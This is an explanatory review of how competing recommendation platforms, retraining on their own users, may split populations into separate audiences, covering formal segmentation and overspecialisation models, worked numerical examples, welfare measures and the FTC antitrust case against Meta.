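# Competition between recommendation platforms and the formation of algorithmic echo chambers: evidence and models

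## What the dispute is about

Recommendation platforms are online services that choose what each user sees with a model trained on users' behaviour. Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X are familiar examples, and Netflix, Spotify and Amazon recommend films, songs and goods in much the same way. People also choose among platforms, and they spend more time on those whose feeds suit them. The models then learn from the users who stay, which in turn affects who stays. Researchers in machine learning, economics and political communication disagree about where this feedback loop leads when several platforms compete for the same people. They dispute whether it divides a population into separate audiences with separate models, whether that division harms anyone, and whether it drives opinions apart. Much of the disagreement is about facts, but some of it arises because people use "echo chamber" to mean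 at least three different things.

### The recommendation loop

When a user opens the app, the platform narrows its stock of items to a few hundred candidates and estimates how likely the user is to respond to each. It bases the estimate on how similar users responded to similar posts, according to *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, a 2023 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. Users count as similar mostly because they have clicked on and watched the same things. Age and location help with new users, but their behaviour soon matters more. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, skipping half of its 20-second videos, leaves reactions to more than half a million of them.

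The social network X (2026), formerly Twitter, has published the code that ranks posts in its main feed. A model estimates the probability of fifteen actions, including a like, a reply, a repost, a block and a report. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the products, adjusts the total (to keep one author from filling the feed, for instance) and sorts the posts by score. Blocks, mutes and reports have negative weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a like has weight 1, a reply 5 and a block −10. A post with a 10% chance of a like, a 4% chance of a reply and a 1% chance of a block scores 0.10 + 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.20. An agreeable post with a 15% chance of a like and no chance of any other action scores lower, at 0.15.

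The weighted actions are forms of engagement, which is measured activity such as clicks, watch time, replies and shares. Platforms rank by engagement because they can measure it immediately for every item and every user. A company may care more about whether somebody is still a customer next year, but nobody has a good way to trace that back to the choice of one video. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls engagement a proxy.

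The platform then records what the user did and trains the next version of the model on those records. This completes what *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) describes as a "loop of prediction, interaction, and retraining".

The loop leaves two gaps in the data. The first is what engineers call exposure bias. People can react only to what the platform showed them, so a missing click may mean that the user dislikes such items or has never come across one. The second gap is people who are absent altogether. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) illustrates it with 1,000 imaginary users in two groups of 495 and 505. The platform has a 50% chance of finding something to recommend to a member of the larger group and a 40% chance for a member of the smaller one. Users who get no recommendation leave, and the newcomers who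 replace them are more likely to come from whichever group is larger at the time. Over time the smaller group shrinks to a small part of the audience, even though the two groups were almost equal at the start. The rule about newcomers is a crude version of homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like themselves, or of algorithms to connect them.

A platform can narrow the first gap by exploring, which means showing people things outside their record and observing how they respond. TikTok does this a lot. But exploration yields no data on people who have left or never joined, and they are the people who matter for the question of rival platforms.

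### Three things called echo chambers

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein brought "echo chamber" into the debate about the internet in 2001, and the activist Eli Pariser coined "filter bubble" a decade later. According to *Filter bubble*, a 2019 article in the Internet Policy Review, neither defined his term clearly, and many writers now treat the two as synonyms. *Echo chambers, filter bubbles, and polarisation*, a 2022 literature review from the Reuters Institute, draws a useful distinction between them. An echo chamber is a setting in which people meet mostly views or content like their own, whatever the cause. A filter bubble is an echo chamber produced by an algorithm's selection, without any active choice by the person inside it. For example, someone who creates an echo chamber by muting every opponent is not in a filter bubble.

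That settles the cause, but not what has become closed, which could be one person's feed, a platform's audience, or the range of people a model can predict. In an invented example, a town is evenly split over a proposed bypass, and its residents have two video apps, Alder and Birch.

Suppose everyone uses Alder. Its model has learned from both supporters and opponents of the bypass and predicts both groups very well, so it sends supporters clips in favour of the bypass and opponents clips against it. Each resident's feed is narrow, but Alder's audience is as mixed as the town. In *What is Media Diversity and Do Recommender Systems Have It?*, Bengani, Stray and Thorburn (2023) similarly distinguish the variety of items one user sees from the variety of users one item reaches. They add that variety may concern sources, viewpoints, topics or formats, so a resident could have varied sources but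 not varied viewpoints by watching twenty channels that all oppose the bypass.

Now suppose most opponents move to Birch because its owner has come out against the road. Nine in ten of Birch's users are then opponents, which makes it an echo platform, meaning that one political camp forms a large majority across the whole platform. Their feeds need not be narrow, because both camps like to watch the council debates, where both sides speak. Because the two camps have the same viewing habits, a model that Birch trains on opponents would predict what supporters watch just as well.

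In the last version, the young use Alder and the old use Birch. Each age group is evenly split over the road, so neither app has a political majority. The young watch short clips, the old watch long ones, and nobody's feed leans one way. Alder's model would still make very poor recommendations for a pensioner. The learning theorists study this condition, which may have nothing to do with politics.

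TikTok is a real case of a model assigned to one population. In January 2026 its Chinese parent, ByteDance, completed a deal that put the American app into a joint venture with non-Chinese investors, and Fortune (2026) reported that the venture would retrain the recommendation algorithm using only US data. The venture made the same commitment in a statement on the site of the investment firm Silver Lake. It is unclear how far the retraining has gone. Four months after the deal, Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that the venture had given no timeline or status update. In a July opinion, the Department of Justice (2026) described the algorithm as revised. Either way, the model is separated from the rest of TikTok by country, and Americans of every political persuasion share it.

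All three versions of the town leave out people's other sources of information. Most people multi-home, meaning they use several platforms, and they also read newspapers and watch television. An opponent of the bypass may spend the evening on Birch and still hear the case for the road on the local news. For this reason, according to the Reuters Institute review, data from a single platform can never show that anyone lives in an echo chamber.

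### Polarisation

People worry about echo chambers chiefly because they expect them to polarise opinion, but polarisation is distinct from echo chambers and has more than one meaning. Ideological polarisation is the distance between groups' opinions, and affective polarisation is hostility between groups. Either can grow without the other. The town's two camps could stop speaking to each other without changing their positions on the road, or move far apart on the road and stay on good terms.

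A small model from De Pasquale and colleagues shows what it takes to get from a narrow feed to ideological polarisation. A user's opinion *x* lies between 0 and 1. After each item the opinion moves a fraction α of the way towards the stance *r* of that item:

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,x_t + \alpha\, r_t$$

The platform shows items of stance 1 to everyone above 0.5 and items of stance 0 to everyone else. If two residents start at 0.6 and 0.4 and α is 0.1, they reach about 0.86 and 0.14 after ten items. If α is zero, their feeds are just as one-sided, but they stay at 0.6 and 0.4. The feed determines the direction of the drift, but residents drift only if α is above zero. The size of α depends on people, so a theory of ranking can't determine it.

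The ranking rule in that model also assumes that people engage with what they agree with, but De Pasquale and colleagues note that people sometimes engage with what offends or enrages them. A feed that showed opponents of the bypass the most obnoxious supporters in town would not be narrow by any count of viewpoints, but it could plausibly still raise affective polarisation.

Polarisation can also grow without feeds. According to the Reuters Institute review, many social scientists think causes such as the cues political parties give their followers and the make-up of the places where people live matter more than media use.

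### Loss, risk and equilibrium

The formal models in this debate represent a platform as a learner, which is a prediction model that the platform keeps updating, and describe users by how well each learner predicts them. Loss is the error of a model on one user. If the model gave a 30% chance that a user would finish a clip and she did finish it, the loss under one common measure, squared error, is (1 − 0.3)² = 0.49. Risk is the average loss over a group. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (Dean, Curmei and colleagues, 2022) uses risk to stand for a group's dissatisfaction with a service. This is a strong simplification, because a model that correctly predicts with certainty that someone will watch two hours of quarrels has no loss on that person, regardless of how the two hours affected them.

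The measured effect of dividing users between platforms depends heavily on which group one averages over. Suppose that in the town divided by age, with equal numbers of young and old, Alder's model has a risk of 0.1 on the young and 0.5 on the old, and Birch's has the reverse. Total risk, the average loss users suffer on the platforms they use, is 0.1. Full-population risk, the average loss one platform's model would have if everybody used it, is 0.3 for either app. If a compromise model would have a risk of 0.2 on both age groups, then compared with both apps using that model, dividing the town lowers total risk from 0.2 to 0.1 but raises full-population risk from 0.2 to 0.3. People who agree on all these numbers can still disagree about whether the division was a good thing.

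In an equilibrium, no group of users shifts its time between platforms, and retraining leaves every model unchanged. Some equilibria are unstable. If both apps run the compromise model and each has half of the young and half of the old, nobody gains by moving, so this is an equilibrium. But if twenty young people happen to move from Birch to Alder, Alder's data lean young, its next model suits the young slightly better, and more of them follow, which ends the even mix. The divided town is more stable, because a young person who tries Birch faces a risk of 0.5 instead of 0.1 and goes back.

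Dean and colleagues call an equilibrium stable if a small enough disturbance leaves the system near it, and asymptotically stable if the system also returns to it. In a segmented equilibrium, each group uses only one platform. The definitions don't specify how long the system takes to reach equilibrium. The story of the twenty young people also assumes that users switch platforms only to get better predictions.

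### Five views and where they part

Five accounts of the loop compete in the literature.

- Platforms that learn only from their own users split the population. Each model improves for the people it has and fits everyone else badly (overspecialisation), so outsiders stay away and the data that would correct it never arrive.
- The split serves users. People end up with a model that fits them, total risk falls, and more services to choose from would lower it further.
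- Users divide themselves. They pick friends, sources and platforms that match their views, and the algorithms mostly follow choices that people would have made anyway.
- Rivalry pushes platforms apart. Companies that offer the same thing must fight over the same audience, so each has a reason to court a part of the public that its rivals neglect.
- The pursuit of engagement does the harm, with or without rivals, because a monopolist that ranked by predicted engagement would promote the same flattering or infuriating material. Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, describe echo chambers as a cumulative effect of such personalisation that nobody designed.

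These views can be compatible. Someone who thinks the split serves users can accept every step of the learning explanation and measure the outcome by total risk instead of full-population risk. Most of the other disagreements are about facts that researchers can, at least in principle, establish.

The dispute involves five unknowns. The first is how people divide their time among platforms. If most people use several, every platform keeps receiving some data about nearly everybody, and its recommendation model is less likely to lack data on part of the population. The second is why people switch platforms. The learning explanation requires people to notice a better feed and move to it, whereas those who leave because their friends left, or because they dislike the new owner, are sorting themselves. The third is how much, if at all, ranking narrows what people see when their own choices are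 held fixed. The fourth is the size of α, which measures how strongly feeds affect opinions. If α is very small, even extremely one-sided feeds barely change opinions. The fifth is whether competition changes how platforms rank. If a platform ranks the same way whether it has one competitor or ten, the ranking objective is to blame and more competition would not help.

The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that many effects blamed on either users or algorithms arise from the two together, and that researchers are not close to observing this feedback in full, partly because platforms give them too little access. If that is right, there may be no clear answer to how much of an echo chamber users create themselves, even where an experiment can show what happens when a platform changes its ranking.

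## The view that platforms learning only from their own users split the population

According to the learning explanation, the process that drew young people from one app to the other in the invented town is enough to divide a whole population, without political bias or strategy on anyone's part. Dean and colleagues modeled this process mathematically and worked out its eventual outcome.

### Two updates that take turns

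The population in the model consists of groups, which can be as broad as an age bracket or as small as one person. Group $i$ makes up a fraction $\beta_i$ of all users and spends a share $s_{ij}$ of its time on platform $j$, so each group's shares add up to one. Platform $j$ has a single model with parameters $\theta_j$, and $R_i(\theta_j)$ is group $i$'s risk under that model.

Users move first. Each group multiplies its share on every platform by a number that is smaller the higher its risk there, and then rescales the shares so that they add up to one again:

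$$s_{ij}^{\text{new}} = \frac{s_{ij}\,e^{-\gamma R_i(\theta_j)}}{\sum_k s_{ik}\,e^{-\gamma R_i(\theta_k)}}$$

The constant $\gamma$ sets how fast people react. Under this rule, known as multiplicative weights, people change their habits gradually instead of abandoning an app as soon as another is slightly better.

Then the platforms move. Each takes a step of gradient descent, which means nudging its parameters in the direction that most reduces the average loss $L_j$ of the users it has now:

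$$\theta_j^{\text{new}} = \theta_j - \eta\,\nabla L_j(\theta_j)$$

Here $\eta$ is the size of the step. People who are not on the platform do not appear in $L_j$ at all.

Suppose that residents of the invented town, which has two video apps, Alder and Birch, differ only in how much news they like. Of these residents, 40% want no news clips, 40% want one in every ten clips, and 20% want three. Each app shows all its users the same number $t$ of news clips per ten, averaged over many feeds, and a user's loss is the squared difference between $t$ and the number she wants. If Alder is the only app, it settles at the town's average taste, $t = 1$, and total risk is 0.4 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 + 0.2 × 4 = 1.2.

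When Birch opens, it shows 1.1 news clips in ten and Alder shows 0.9. Every group divides its time evenly between the two apps at first, and $\gamma$ is 1. The group that wants three news clips has a risk of 4.41 on Alder and 3.61 on Birch, so after one update it spends 31% of its time on Alder and 69% on Birch. The group that wants none spends 60% on Alder and 40% on Birch. The group that wants one is equally well off on both apps and keeps dividing its time evenly. Alder's audience now wants 0.77 news clips on average and Birch's wants 1.23. With a step size of 0.25, each app moves halfway towards its audience's average, to about 0.83 and 1.17. The gap between the apps has grown from 0.2 to 0.33, which gives people more reason to move in the next round. After enough rounds, Birch has only the group that wants three and shows three, while Alder has everybody else and shows 0.5.

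### Why total risk cannot rise

In these symbols, total risk is

$$R_{\text{total}} = \sum_i \sum_j \beta_i\, s_{ij}\, R_i(\theta_j)$$

Total risk is both an average of the risks that groups face on the platforms they use and an average of the platforms' losses $L_j$, weighted by use. When users update, they shift time from worse platforms to better ones, which lowers each group's risk as long as the models stay fixed. When platforms retrain, the gradient step lowers every $L_j$ as long as the audiences stay fixed and the step is not so long that it overshoots. Since the two sides take turns, total risk falls at every move until neither side can improve. In the round above, it drops from 1.21 to 1.16 when the users move and to 1.15 when the platforms retrain.

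No single group has the same guarantee. For the people who want one news clip, risk rises from 0.01 to 0.03 during that round because both apps have moved away from them in opposite directions.

### Why mixed audiences do not last

Falling total risk shows that the process has a direction, and Dean and colleagues use a property called concavity to show that it ends in a division. With the models fixed, total risk is a weighted sum of the shares, so it is linear in them. If the platforms instead adapt fully to the shares, the resulting total risk, $F$, is the minimum of many linear functions, one for each possible set of models, and such a minimum is concave. This means that along any straight line through the possible shares, the graph of $F$ is an arch or a straight line. A process that always lowers total risk cannot settle partway along an arch, so it ends up at the corners of the space,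 the segmented states where every share is either 0 or 1.

The town shows the arch. Keep the people who want no news on Alder and those who want three clips on Birch, and let the middle group spend a fraction $a$ of its time on Alder. Once both apps have adapted,

$$F(a) = \frac{0.4\,a}{1+a} + \frac{0.32\,(1-a)}{0.6-0.4\,a}$$

This is 0.533 when the middle group is entirely on Birch ($a = 0$), rises to 0.56 at $a = 0.25$, and falls to 0.2 when the group is entirely on Alder. At the top of the arch, Alder shows 0.2 and Birch 1.8, so the middle group is 0.8 away from what it wants on either app and has no reason to move. This equilibrium is unstable because a few extra visits to either app would draw the whole group there.

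Two of the three possible splits are stable. In the better one, with total risk 0.2, Alder has the groups that want no clips and one clip, and Birch has the group that wants three. In the worse one, with total risk 0.533, Alder has only the group that wants none, and Birch serves the other two with 1.67 clips. The middle group would gain if everyone could agree to reorganise, but it stays on Birch because its risk there is 0.44, compared with 1 on Alder. Which split the town reaches depends on where the apps begin. The same updates lead to the better split if the apps start at 0.9 and 1.1, and to the worse one if they start at 0 and 1.5. The third split, with the middle group alone on one app and both extremes on the other, puts both apps at 1, and the slightest disturbance breaks it up. Dean and colleagues note that finding the best split is a version of k-means clustering, a standard problem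 of sorting points into groups. That problem is computationally hard in general, so apps and users that look only one step ahead shouldn't be expected to solve it.

The theorem has one exception, which Dean and colleagues call a balanced state. A group can keep using several platforms if each already serves that group as well as any model could. The people who want one news clip could divide their time between two apps in any proportion if both happened to show one. A small change in anyone's tastes would end this coincidence. The exception matters more when two groups need the same model. In the town's dispute over the bypass, supporters and opponents with the same viewing habits would count as one group, whatever they thought of each other, so the learning explanation gives no reason for them to end up on different apps.

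A model at $t$ has a full-population risk of $1.2 + (t-1)^2$. In the better split, this risk is 1.45 for Alder and 5.2 for Birch, compared with 1.2 for the single app they replaced. Both models are therefore worse for the average resident than the single app was, even though total risk has fallen by five sixths.

### How much of this carries over to real platforms

The proof extends beyond these exact updates. It assumes that users' time would all move to the best platform if the models stayed fixed, and that platforms would reach the best model for their audience if the audience stayed fixed. It also assumes that each group's risk is a convex function of the model's parameters, so any local minimum is also a global one. Convexity holds for simple linear models but not for the large neural networks that commercial platforms run.

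In the segmentation theorem, a group can be one person and a share can be a share of that person's time, so the theorem implies that in a stable state each person uses a single platform, apart from the balanced exception. Most people use several. Dean and colleagues allow a group to stand for a kind of task, so that somebody could use one service for music and another for news. This makes the theorem consistent with people using several platforms, but also harder to test. People may also keep an app out of habit, and the theorem does not cover somebody who always spends a fifth of her time on Alder, however bad its feed.

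A larger doubt is that real recommenders personalise what they show. The apps in the example show everyone the same mix, so one number has to serve groups with different tastes. A real recommender takes a user's history as input and shows different things to different people, and the better it does this, the less any group loses by sharing a model with the others. In the limit, one set of parameters is best for every group at once. Every state in which all platforms have that model is then balanced, and there is no pressure for the groups to split between platforms. How strongly the theorem applies therefore depends on how much conflict between tastes remains after personalisation, which is an empirical question.

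Dean and colleagues ran their process on data from the 2018 California census, with three learners that predicted people's commuting times. The data covered six racial groups, the smallest 1.2% of the population and the largest 61%. Each group's participation started out split about evenly among the learners, and the groups ended up segmented. This shows that the result holds with realistic differences between groups, but the choices were simulated, and people don't choose apps for their predictions of commuting time.

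Dean and colleagues' examples from actual markets are more suggestive. Most people in China who stream music use Tencent, most in Mexico use Spotify, and most in the Middle East and North Africa use Anghami. If many Western listeners put Arabic and Indian songs in the same playlists, Spotify may learn to pair the two in a way that people from those cultures find wrong or offensive. Those people mostly use other platforms, so Spotify doesn't get the data that would correct the pairing. Dean and colleagues claim only that learning would reinforce the division of the market, which network effects and competition between firms may have produced in the first place.

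### Learning from one user at a time

In the model so far, a platform sees its whole audience before each update, but actual platforms get their data piecemeal. Su and Dean (2024), in *Learning from Streaming Data when Users Choose*, analysed a process in which users arrive one at a time and each picks a service. Only the chosen service updates its model, taking one gradient step on that user's loss. The steps shrink over time, so later arrivals change the models less. To allow for mistakes, Su and Dean have each user pick a service at random with probability $\zeta$ and otherwise pick the one with the lowest loss for her.

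The earlier argument fails here because a step that helps one user can hurt the rest of the audience and raise the average loss. Su and Dean proved that the process still settles, with probability one, where the gradient of users' average loss is zero. Part of the difficulty is that every change in a model also changes who picks it. But users on the border between two services have the same loss on both, so when a small change makes them switch, the average does not change to first order, and one can calculate the gradient as if nobody had switched.

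They then tried the process on 38,221 records from the 2018 Alabama census, with services that predicted whether a person had a job. As they added services, accuracy rose on each service's own users but fell on the whole population. When users always chose the best service, accuracy on the whole population declined as training went on.

### The overspecialisation trap

Narang, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Learning under User Choice*, kept the streaming process and replaced the random mistakes with loyalty. Every user $z$ has a platform $\pi(z)$ that she prefers for reasons unrelated to its current model, such as habit, familiarity or the presence of friends. Writing $\ell(z;\theta_j)$ for her loss on platform $j$, the choice rule is

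$$\text{platform chosen by } z = \begin{cases} \pi(z) & \text{with probability } \tau \\ \text{the } j \text{ with the lowest } \ell(z;\theta_j) & \text{with probability } 1-\tau \end{cases}$$

At $\tau = 1$ people ignore quality and at $\tau = 0$ they care about nothing else. The process again goes downhill on average, this time on the potential function

$$f(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\tau\,\ell(z;\theta_{\pi(z)}) + (1-\tau)\min_j \ell(z;\theta_j)\Big]$$

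where $\Theta$ stands for all the models together. This is total risk for a population that follows its loyalties part of the time. It contains each user's loss on the platforms she actually visits, so a platform can be terrible for people who never visit it without adding anything to $f$.

The theorem on the trap shows how bad the outcome can be. For any $\tau$ of at least one half, any small number $\varepsilon$ and any larger number $\Gamma$, there is a market in which some model has a full-population risk of at most $\varepsilon$, yet the process is certain to end in a state where at least one platform's full-population risk is $\Gamma$ or more. Tony Ginart and colleagues had already established that competing predictors do worse on the general population than a single predictor would. Narang and colleagues add that ordinary step-by-step learning leads to this outcome.

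In a numerical example of the market in their proof, each user has one feature $x$, with an average square of 1. The right prediction is $9x$ for 1% of users and $-x$ for the other 99%. The 1% prefer Alder, and the 99% prefer Birch. Each platform's model is a slope that multiplies $x$, and its risk on a group is the squared difference between its slope and the group's.

Within a group, all the users who shop for quality make the same choice, so there are only four arrangements to check. If all shoppers from both groups are on Alder, Birch learns only from its loyal users and fits them perfectly. The shoppers from that group would then switch to Birch, so the arrangement is unstable. The same happens if all the shoppers are on Birch. In the third arrangement, each group's shoppers are on the other group's favourite platform. If more than half of all choices follow loyalty, the 1% still make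 up a larger share of Alder's audience than of Birch's. Alder therefore still serves them better, and their shoppers return to it. This leaves the arrangement in which all users are on their favourite platform. Alder's slope is then 9, and its full-population risk is 0.99 × 10² = 99. Birch's slope is −1, and its full-population risk is 1.

When $\tau$ is below one half, shoppers outnumber loyal users and the swap can sustain itself. At $\tau = 0.3$ it puts Alder at a slope of about −0.96 and Birch at about −0.77, and the full-population risk of both is close to 1, so neither is trapped. The arrangement with everyone on her favourite is still possible too, and in that one Alder's risk is still 99. The same market can end either way, depending on where the models start, so there is no longer a single end state whose risk one could calculate. That is why Narang and colleagues stop at one half.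 (At exactly one half the swap makes the two models identical, and the comparison in the printed proof gives a tie.)

The numbers also make the theorem less alarming than it sounds. The "good" model that Alder fails to find has a slope of −0.9 and a full-population risk of 0.99. That risk is low because the people the model fails, whose risk under it is 98, make up only 1% of the population. Alder is useless to the other 99%, but Alder and Birch each serve their own users perfectly.

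The trap is more troubling when one model could serve everybody. Suppose half of all users have the features $(1, 0)$, half have $(0, 1)$, and the correct prediction is $x_1 + 10x_2$. A model with the weights 1 and 10 makes no errors. Suppose also that Alder starts with both weights at zero and trains only on the first half. It learns the first weight, but its second weight never changes because $x_2$ is zero for all of its users. It predicts 0 for the other half, where the correct value is 10. The squared error for those users is 100, so Alder's full-population risk is 50. Birch trains only on the second half, so it learns the weight 10 but never the other, and its full-population risk is 0.5. Once the apps are in this state, no user has any reason to switch, whatever the value of $\tau$.

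This division lasts only because neither app has data from the other's half of the users. The users' needs don't require it, since either app could serve everyone without loss if its model were complete. A modest number of visitors from the other half would end the division. If some of the second half picked Alder at random, as in Su and Dean's version of the process, Alder's second weight would drift towards 10 and stay there. The same would happen if loyalty were unrelated to people's features, because Alder's loyal users would then be a representative sample of everyone. The division therefore depends on people's loyalties matching the features a model has to learn about. Narang and colleagues assume this match, and to that extent their theorem starts with a divided population and explains why the models don't reunite it.

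### Tests on real data with simulated loyalties

Narang and colleagues also ran the process on three datasets and compared each learner with a pooled baseline, a model trained on everyone's data.

| Dataset | What the learners predict | Size | Learners | Source of the simulated loyalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens | Ratings of the 200 most-rated films | 69,474 users | 5 | Clusters of users with similar features |
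| Census, Alabama 2018 | Whether a person has a job | 38,221 people | 5 | Clusters of people with similar features |
| Amazon reviews | Whether a review is positive | Up to 30,000 reviews | 9 | One platform for each product category |

They set $\tau$ to 0.3, below the theorem's range, and large gaps appeared on all three. In a version with one market leader, the worst learner reached about 47% accuracy on the census task, slightly worse than tossing a coin, against 79% for the baseline. On MovieLens its average squared error was above 5.6, against about 2.95. In another version, where most of the learners were good for the whole population, two still ended 22 to 25 percentage points below the baseline on the census task. With $\tau$ at 0.7, one learner finished at about 60% accuracy.

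The size of the gap on MovieLens partly reflects how crude the learners are. Ratings there run from half a star to five, so guessing 2.75 stars for every film can never give a squared error above 5.1. A learner that does worse than this is extrapolating wildly from the users it was trained on, and a company running a commercial platform would presumably notice. But Narang and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the census test with small neural networks, so the gap doesn't seem to be limited to linear models.

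The simulated loyalties are a more serious limitation. All the MovieLens ratings come from a single service, so the data contain no choices between rivals. To simulate those choices, Narang and colleagues used an algorithm to sort users into five clusters and gave each cluster its own favourite platform. The algorithm sorted users by features that summarised their ratings, so people with similar taste in films automatically became loyal to the same platform. In the Amazon test, everyone who reviewed a given category of product had the same favourite. The experiments therefore assume the alignment between taste and loyalty that the trap requires. They show that models specialise badly if loyalty follows taste this closely, but not how closely it does so among real people choosing between Netflix and its rivals, or between TikTok and YouTube.

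### When users want something other than accuracy

In the models discussed so far, users who choose by quality pick the platform that predicts them best. Shekhtman and Dean (2024), in *Strategic Usage in a Multi-Learner Setting*, studied users who want a favourable decision whether or not it is accurate, such as loan applicants. For recommendation platforms, the closest equivalent is perhaps a spammer who moves to whichever service fails to filter him.

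In a simplified version of their main example, applicants have two scores, each good or bad, and only those with two good scores repay. One lender approves anyone with a good first score, and the other approves anyone with a good second score. Defaulters with one good score apply to the lender that uses that score. The first lender then retrains on its current applicants. They all have a good first score, so only the second score separates repayers from defaulters, and the lender switches to it. For the same reason, the other lender switches to the first score. The defaulters then switch lenders, the lenders switch scores again, and the cycle repeats forever. Applicants never settle into a stable division between the lenders, even though requiring two good scores would identify every repayer and defaulter correctly.

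The cycle stops if the lenders keep their old data. After one exchange, each lender has data on both kinds of defaulter and approves only applicants with two good scores. Shekhtman and Dean proved that in such markets, if a perfect rule exists, any amount of memory is enough for every service to predict correctly for all its current users after a finite time. Real platforms keep old logs, which weakens the version of the learning argument in which an app loses what it learned about young users after they leave. But old logs don't help a platform learn about people who never used it.

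### Who is harmed if everyone is well served

Suppose a third app opens in the town, so that each of the three groups has its own app. Total risk is then zero. The three models have full-population risks of 2.2, 1.2 and 5.2, but no user experiences these losses, because they come from applying each model to people who use the other apps. The same is true of the market in the proof of the trap theorem, where every user ends up with zero loss.

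The harm may fall on the platform. Narang and colleagues assume that each learner aims to minimise its full-population risk, which makes sense for a company that wants to grow beyond its present audience. Su and Dean had argued that this is the wrong goal when people are free to choose a platform, and that the loss users actually experience should count instead. If they are right, a high full-population risk is only a commercial problem for the platform.

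Some users do lose, however. When the town had one app, the people who wanted one news clip in ten got exactly that. With two apps, they share an app with users at one extreme and get a compromise, so their risk rises to 0.25 in the better split and 0.44 in the worse. Others lose because they cannot choose freely. Suppose a few residents want three news clips in ten but stay on Alder because all their friends are there. Alder shows 0.5, so their loss is 6.25, compared with 4 on the town's single app. This harm falls only on groups too small to affect the average, because Alder's model would shift towards a larger group.

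Even well-served users have fewer good alternatives. The group on Birch has no loss there but would have a loss of 6.25 on Alder, so Birch could let its service get much worse before these users left. They would also be poorly served if Birch closed or their tastes changed.

None of these losses involves opinions. The trap formalises only the fit between a model and its audience, although Narang and colleagues write that it "formalizes the echo chamber phenomenon". Their users have no views, never interact with one another and don't change in response to what they see. For the trap to produce a political echo chamber, people's loyalty to platforms would have to correlate with their politics, and people with different politics would have to need different models.

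## The view that dividing users among platforms serves them better

Users' tastes conflict, so a single model for everyone has to be a compromise, and a choice of platforms lets each group find a model closer to what it wants. A model that works badly for people who never use it doesn't harm them. Anyone who judges a market by its users' experience can therefore accept the whole learning explanation and still welcome the outcome.

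### Total risk as a measure of welfare

Dean and colleagues build this judgement into their definition of social welfare, which rises whenever total risk falls. They call the definition utilitarian because it depends on the sum of everyone's experiences. In their model, total risk never increases as users move and platforms retrain, so welfare never falls.

Hashimoto and colleagues showed in 2018 that a lone learner can drive a minority away by minimising its average loss, because each departure leaves the next model with less data on the minority. If there is a second platform, those who leave can go there, and it learns from them. Dean and colleagues conclude that small groups can do better with several platforms than with one, but they don't claim that every small group will. Total risk weights groups by size, so it can be at its minimum even when a tiny group gets terrible service.

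### What one more platform adds

Suppose a platform splits into two companies, each with the same model and half of every group. At first nothing changes for users. Dean and colleagues proved that this even split is unstable if at least one group on the old platform would prefer a different model. A small difference between the two copies is then enough to move users and models towards a state with strictly lower total risk.

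When loss is squared error, the size of the gain has a simple formula. If fractions $p$ and $1-p$ of the old audience end up on the two new platforms, and their average tastes are $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, the average loss falls by

$$p(1-p)(\mu_1-\mu_2)^2$$

If everyone in the invented town uses one app, the total risk is 1.2. In the better of the two stable divisions, 80% of residents use Alder, where the average taste is 0.5 news clips in ten, and 20% use Birch, where the average is 3. This division lowers the total risk by 0.8 × 0.2 × 2.5² = 1.0, to 0.2. If the two audiences had the same average taste, adding the second app would not lower the risk.

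Dean and colleagues also simulated a growing market. They started with 50 groups and two learners, waited for the market to settle, split a random learner in two, and repeated this until there were as many learners as groups. Total risk fell as the number of learners grew, but some groups ended up with higher risk after a split, as the town's middle group did when Birch opened.

The market can also settle on a poor division of users, for the same reason that k-means clustering can. The usual k-means algorithm assigns each data point to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats. Users choosing platforms and platforms retraining their models do much the same, with groups of users as the points and models as the centres. The process stops when neither step brings an improvement, and where it stops depends on the starting positions. A market can't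 be rerun from different starting points to find the best result, as the algorithm can.

In an example adapted from Dean and colleagues, 49% of people want one-minute videos, 49% want two-minute videos and 2% want 21-minute videos. The best arrangement of two apps has one showing 1.5-minute videos to the majority and the other showing 21-minute videos to the rest, with a total risk of 0.245. But the market can also settle with only the one-minute group on the first app and everyone else on the second, which then shows videos of about 2.7 minutes. The two-minute group stays because the first app's one-minute videos are even further from the length it wants. Total risk is then 6.9, about 28 times as high, and nearly all of the loss falls on the 2% who want long videos.

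If the second app split in two, both of its groups could have exactly what they wanted, so a bad division of users is an argument for more platforms. In the theorem, however, the newcomer starts with a trained model and half of an established company's users, neither of which a start-up has.

### The antitrust case

The welfare argument depends on users leaving services that disappoint them. Cooper and Arnao, of the Knight-Georgetown Institute, argue that social media users often can't leave, and that this results in poor feeds. A large platform has more data for matching people to posts, and their friends already use it, so people may stay even if they would prefer another platform's design. Because the service is free, the company earns more by raising what advertisers will pay, and advertisers pay for attention. Cooper and Arnao compare the platform to a party host who sees a guest finish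 a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest is trying to eat better. They think stronger competition would force companies to design feeds around what people want on reflection.

TikTok's success is an obvious objection, since it was a new competitor that also ranks by engagement. Cooper and Arnao reply that TikTok found a better way to do what advertisers already wanted, and that newcomers will keep doing this as long as the market is hard to enter and depends on attention. They concede a good deal here, because if ad-funded newcomers copy the incumbents' objective, the number of companies matters less than how they make money.

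An American court has examined whether users can leave a platform. The FTC (2025), the federal competition regulator, argued that Meta had tripled the number of ads on Facebook and Instagram "without material reduction in use". Judge James Boasberg answered in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) that the ads had become more relevant and the apps had improved, and he ruled that Meta has no monopoly. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal District Court Rejects the FTC's Monopolization Case Against Meta Platforms* (2025) summarises the part of the evidence that came from outages. When Facebook and Instagram went down in October 2021, use of TikTok and YouTube rose more than use of other apps. When TikTok went offline for about half a day in January 2025, Facebook and Instagram gained the largest shares of the diverted time.

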